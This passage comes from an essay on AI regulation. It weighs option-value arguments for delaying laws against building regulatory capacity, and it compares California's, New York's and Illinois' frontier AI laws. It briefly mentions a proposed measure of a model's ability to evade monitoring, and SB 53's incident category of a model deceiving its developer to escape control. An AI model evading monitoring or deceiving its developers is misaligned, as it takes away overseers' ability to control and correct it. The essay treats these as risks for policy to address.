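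Kaplan's examples show that loss can be a poor measure of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could stop GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable model. Such a limit would not remove the fear that starts a race, because a company that kept to it would still have to worry about what its rivals were gaining from reinforcement learning.

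Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable, and the companies cannot share a single numerical limit. Independent evaluators could check whether each company stayed within its own limit. Even then, an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would restore the option to wait only if no other company was close enough to overtake them.

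## Delaying AI laws or building the capacity to make them

Unlike an agreement between two AI companies, a law can bind every company in the legislature's territory. Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues from option value that legislatures should mostly hold off on AI laws for now. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, also argue from option value and oppose early restrictions, but they want governments to spend heavily on preparing to regulate.

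### An unpassed bill as a real option

Before the end of January 2025, American states already had 444 AI bills pending, as Rinehart (2025) noted in *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists*. Supporters of such bills often complain that technology outruns the law. In *The Value of Waiting* (2025), Rinehart replies that a widening gap can be a reason to wait, because a regulator who has not yet acted holds a real option. His argument has five premises:

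1. Nobody yet knows which AI harms will need new law.
2. A law passed too soon is hard to undo.
3. A legislature that waits can still act when it knows more.
4. Existing law can deal with harms in the meantime.
5. For existential risks, detection is more important than prevention.

He concludes that states should leave most AI bills unpassed until legislators understand what needs regulating.

Rinehart mostly assumes that laws are hard to undo, but others have argued for it. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare adopting a law to an investment whose cost legislators cannot recover if the law proves ineffective. The Regulatory Review adds that agreement on a rule is often so hard to reach that officials leave the rule alone even when the evidence changes.

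The difficulty for Rinehart is that a legislature that finds it hard to repeal a law will usually find it hard to pass one. Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. An invented example shows how this affects the choice. Suppose a law costs companies 2 before anyone learns whether a danger is real and 8 afterwards, and reduces the loss in a dangerous world from 100 to 20. If the legislature passes the law now and the danger proves unreal, it repeals the law in time to save the 8 with probability $u$. If it waits and the danger proves real, it passes the law in time with probability $s$. Passing the law now then has the lower expected cost if the probability of danger is above

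$$p^* = \frac{2 + 8(1-u)}{72(1-s) + 8(1-u)}.$$

| Chance of repealing an unneeded law | Chance of passing a needed law in time | Pass the law now if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 4% |

Rinehart's advice works best for a legislature that passes laws quickly and almost never repeals them, an unusual combination. A legislature that is slow to pass and repeal laws should act at a much lower probability of danger than one that does both quickly. An expiry date would make an unneeded law easy to drop, as in the last row, provided legislators could still renew a needed one.

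If the harm is permanent and arrives before any law could, $s$ is zero and the option to legislate later is worthless. Recent state laws suggest how long legislation takes. California's SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and came into force three months later. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and comes into force in January 2027. A year's warning would have been about enough for California's law but too little for New York's. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and legislators would probably need longer to agree on a ban or a licensing system.

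The option keeps more of its value when a late law can still stop the harm, or when a court can make the company pay for it. Rinehart points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, along with discrimination cases and the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products. These offer protection against a biased hiring tool but are much weaker against a sudden catastrophe, because most of them work after somebody has been hurt. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software flaws. They think a company could probably have legally released a similar model to the public without warning.

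Rinehart's preference for detection is a reason to pass some of the bills that his conclusion would leave unpassed. A government cannot detect a danger inside a company unless the company reports it, an employee reveals it or an inspector finds it, and each of these may require new law. Detection is also of little use unless somebody can respond. Rinehart would leave speculative risks to the federal government, which has more expertise than the states but, judging by the 2023 figures, passes few laws.

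Waiting also hurts companies, as Rinehart acknowledges. While the government keeps open its option to regulate, they can't be sure what the law will be. In a model by Fagan and Khan, a crisis becomes more likely over time, and citizens can also spend money to protect themselves. If citizens' precautions work best in combination with the government's, a law that comes too early or too late can lead citizens to do less. An AI company might similarly put off safety spending until it knows what the law will require.

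Option value doesn't always count against regulation. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* points out that a rule can itself keep options open. A temporary limit on publishing model weights would be an example.

### Preparing to regulate

Rinehart's argument deals with one half of a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains it, people know too little about a technology to control it well when it is new. By the time they know enough, too many people depend on the technology to allow effective control. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, try to deal with both halves. They start from four premises:

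1. AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build.

They conclude that governments should avoid restrictive rules for now and build the ability to regulate well later. This means collecting information from companies, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping companies secure their model weights against theft, and hiring experts. It is the approach Lempert and Hammitt proposed for climate policy in 1993, but with a larger budget.

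The two arguments differ on the fourth premise. If a government could assemble a competent regulator within weeks, it could safely follow Rinehart's advice, but Winter and Bullock give good reasons to doubt that it could assemble one so quickly. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, American federal hiring is slow, and a new agency needs practice before it can handle secret information safely.

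Some of the measures take little work. Under a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the government every few months, and they didn't object to the basic idea. But capacity that rests on an executive order can disappear under the next president. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

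Winter and Bullock also apply option value to deregulation. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock argue that Congress passes so few laws that it probably would not have reversed the ban or replaced the state laws with federal ones. Anyone who opposes early AI laws because they are hard to undo has the same reason to oppose an early ban on such laws.

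### The claim that spending should be almost unlimited

Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping options open. They argue that even a measure with only a 5 percent chance of some benefit would be worth it a thousand times over.

That depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose that managing the arrival of such AI well is worth \$100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and that a testing program costs \$1 billion. If the program has a 5 percent chance of helping, it breaks even when that help is worth \$20 billion. This is only 0.02 percent of the \$100 trillion, so the program looks like a good bet. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, the help would have to be worth \$20 trillion, or 20 percent of the total. A program costing \$1 trillion would need a 20 percent improvement just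 to break even.

Returns also diminish, because an agency hires the best people and runs the most useful tests first. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds \$10 billion of expected benefit. With a budget of $B$ billion dollars, one more dollar then adds $10/(B\ln 2)$ dollars of benefit, so spending should stop at about \$14 billion, where an extra dollar adds only a dollar of benefit. If that dollar could do five dollars' worth of good in another program, spending should stop at about \$2.9 billion.

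Raising the stakes doesn't remove this limit if the other program protects against the same danger. If the future is worth a hundred times as much, a dollar spent on either safety research or testing is also worth a hundred times as much, so the government still has to compare how much each reduces the danger. People are scarcer than money, and an expert who joins a government office may be leaving a safety team at a company. Political capital is also limited, since a Congress that passes 27 bills in a year may have to give up another bill to pass one on AI.

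Even if these objections are right, the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could grow many times over and still be far below the limit in the example. Winter and Bullock report that Britain gives its counterpart, the AI Security Institute, about ten times as much. Money alone won't be enough, and they also propose changes to hiring law and a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency.

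### Whether new powers stay unused

A financial option does no harm if its owner leaves it unused, but a government with new powers may use them too soon or for bad purposes. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk but reply that most of their proposals, such as testing and whistleblower protection, give officials knowledge without much power over companies. They would rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies.

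The testing office in the first worked example can show how much this matters. With the office, the expected total cost was 3, compared with 4 for a full early research program and 7.5 for waiting unprepared. Suppose that having the office sometimes tempts the government to pass a harsh law costing 20 although the world is harmless. If this happens in a fraction $f$ of harmless worlds, the expected total becomes

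$$3 + 0.9 \times 20f = 3 + 18f.$$

The early program becomes the better choice once $f$ is above about 6 percent, and waiting unprepared becomes the better choice once $f$ is above 25 percent. An office could also lower the chance of such a mistake. Winter and Bullock expect an uninformed government to regulate more harshly in a crisis than an informed one. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

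They leave broader emergency powers off their list because such powers could be abused. They cite the dispute between the American Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to have used powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But this omission weakens the plan when speed matters most, because officials with excellent information might discover that a model is dangerous and still have to wait for Congress to let them stop it.

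If-then commitments written into law, which Winter and Bullock also support, are a partial answer because they would take effect quickly without a general emergency power. But someone has to choose the trigger years ahead, and Winter and Bullock distrust that kind of prediction.

Winter and Bullock would also let agencies update the definitions in a law. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than \$100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model at the time, after apparently spending less than \$6 million on the final training run of its base model. This is good evidence for Rinehart's warning about premature law. Winter and Bullock conclude instead that an agency should set such thresholds, because it can change them without a new bill. But an agency with that power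 can also extend a law to companies that legislators never meant to cover.

### Rules that officials can revise

Gibson and Tang (2025) apply real options to regulation itself in their Harvard Kennedy School paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They treat a regulation as an investment that the government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. Rinehart's argument is about the option to delay. A government that has passed a rule can still expand, revise or abandon it, if it monitors the results and is willing to reopen its decision.

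Gibson and Tang think ordinary cost-benefit analysis works badly here, because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. Among other methods, they consider breakeven analysis, which calculates how likely or how large a harm must be before a rule is worth its cost. The thresholds in the table of legislatures are an example. They conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, so real-option reasoning does not by itself lead to Rinehart's advice. But their approach depends on governments revising rules, and The Regulatory Review gives reasons to expect they often won't.

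*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a September 2026 George Washington University working paper by the law professors Arden Rowell and Jonathan Wiener, treats revising a rule as part of its original design. It identifies four features of new technologies that should affect how governments regulate them: little is known at first, the technology keeps changing, the best and worst outcomes may be extreme, and people react to the rules. Scheduled reviews and regular updates address the first two. For the third, Rowell and Wiener recommend specifying the extreme outcomes and working through scenarios in advance.

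Most of the models discussed so far leave out the reactions that Rowell and Wiener describe. A company might respond to a threshold by training an AI model just below it, or an industry might organize against a rule and get it repealed. Rowell and Wiener therefore want governments to prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it. For example, better defenses against cyberattacks will still be useful if a company gets around a limit on dangerous AI models.

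A companion paper, Steven Wegener's *Evidence-First Regulation*, proposes a rule for when officials should stop refining their estimates, based on the value of further information. It also proposes scheduled reviews, but these are nonbinding, so an agency that would rather leave a regulation alone could hold the review and change nothing, whereas an expiry date forces a decision.

### What three state laws require

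Each of the three American state laws on the most advanced AI models is mainly a way to get information. The stricter bill SB 1047 would have restricted conduct more directly. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts SB 1047's strict liability for developers with the lighter approach of SB 53, which has no fixed testing regime and does not require a kill switch.

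| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Main information duties | Published safety framework and model reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | Published safety framework; disclosures to the state; incident reports within 72 hours | Annual independent audits of large developers |
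| Main limits on conduct | Developers must follow their own framework and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk | Developers must follow their own framework | None comparable to a ban or a license |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) restricts little. The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it. They choose what the framework says, but must then comply with it. A company can later weaken its framework, but it must publish any substantial change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

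Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report would come too late to serve as a warning. Three of the four kinds involve harm that has already happened, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Earlier signs are more likely to appear in the summaries that large developers must send to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, about the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries are confidential, so their value depends on whether the office employs people who can interpret them. Winter and Bullock doubt that state governments generally have this expertise.

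New York's law became more like California's before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought the original duties were too broad and vague. The amendments also removed a \$100 million cost threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators can therefore correct a new law quickly, at least before companies have spent much on compliance. The amended law also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. This gives New York some of the flexible authority that Winter and Bullock want, along with the risk that officials will use it badly.

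The Illinois law goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. An audit shows a government whether a company is keeping its promises, which the company's own reports may not. Winter and Bullock had named audits as the next step after transparency.

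Rinehart's real-option argument is weak against laws of this kind. The largest companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so these laws add little sunk cost, and the information they produce may help legislators decide whether they need a stricter law. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

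### The economists' call to act now

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a short statement on how AI may transform the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes the economist Anton Korinek, one of the organizers, as warning that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Daron Acemoglu, whose model with Lensman supports adopting AI gradually while evidence comes in, also signed the statement.

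The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these effects and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward benefiting society. They name no specific policy or timeline, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's economic impact is closing*.

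That omission makes the statement hard to evaluate. People can sign it whether they want better employment statistics or a rule that companies must get government approval before releasing a model, and those two policies have very different costs. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a commentary published the same day, predicts that politicians will notice only the urgency and overlook the call for understanding. It cites the European Union's 2016 data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers but also increased market concentration.

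In a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist John Cochrane says that with American unemployment at 4.1 percent, he would wait and deal with problems from AI as they occur. He says that anyone who wants to regulate AI should first identify a market failure and show that regulation would fix it. He also says that many economists are already studying AI.

Cochrane's position is reasonable for unemployment. Job losses show up in regular statistics, and a government can still pay benefits or fund retraining after they begin, though Korinek's point about speed matters if the losses come within a few years. The position is harder to defend for a catastrophe that nobody can reverse. The market failure there is familiar, because a company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the harm. But identifying the market failure doesn't show which law would help,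 and the economists don't name one in their statement.
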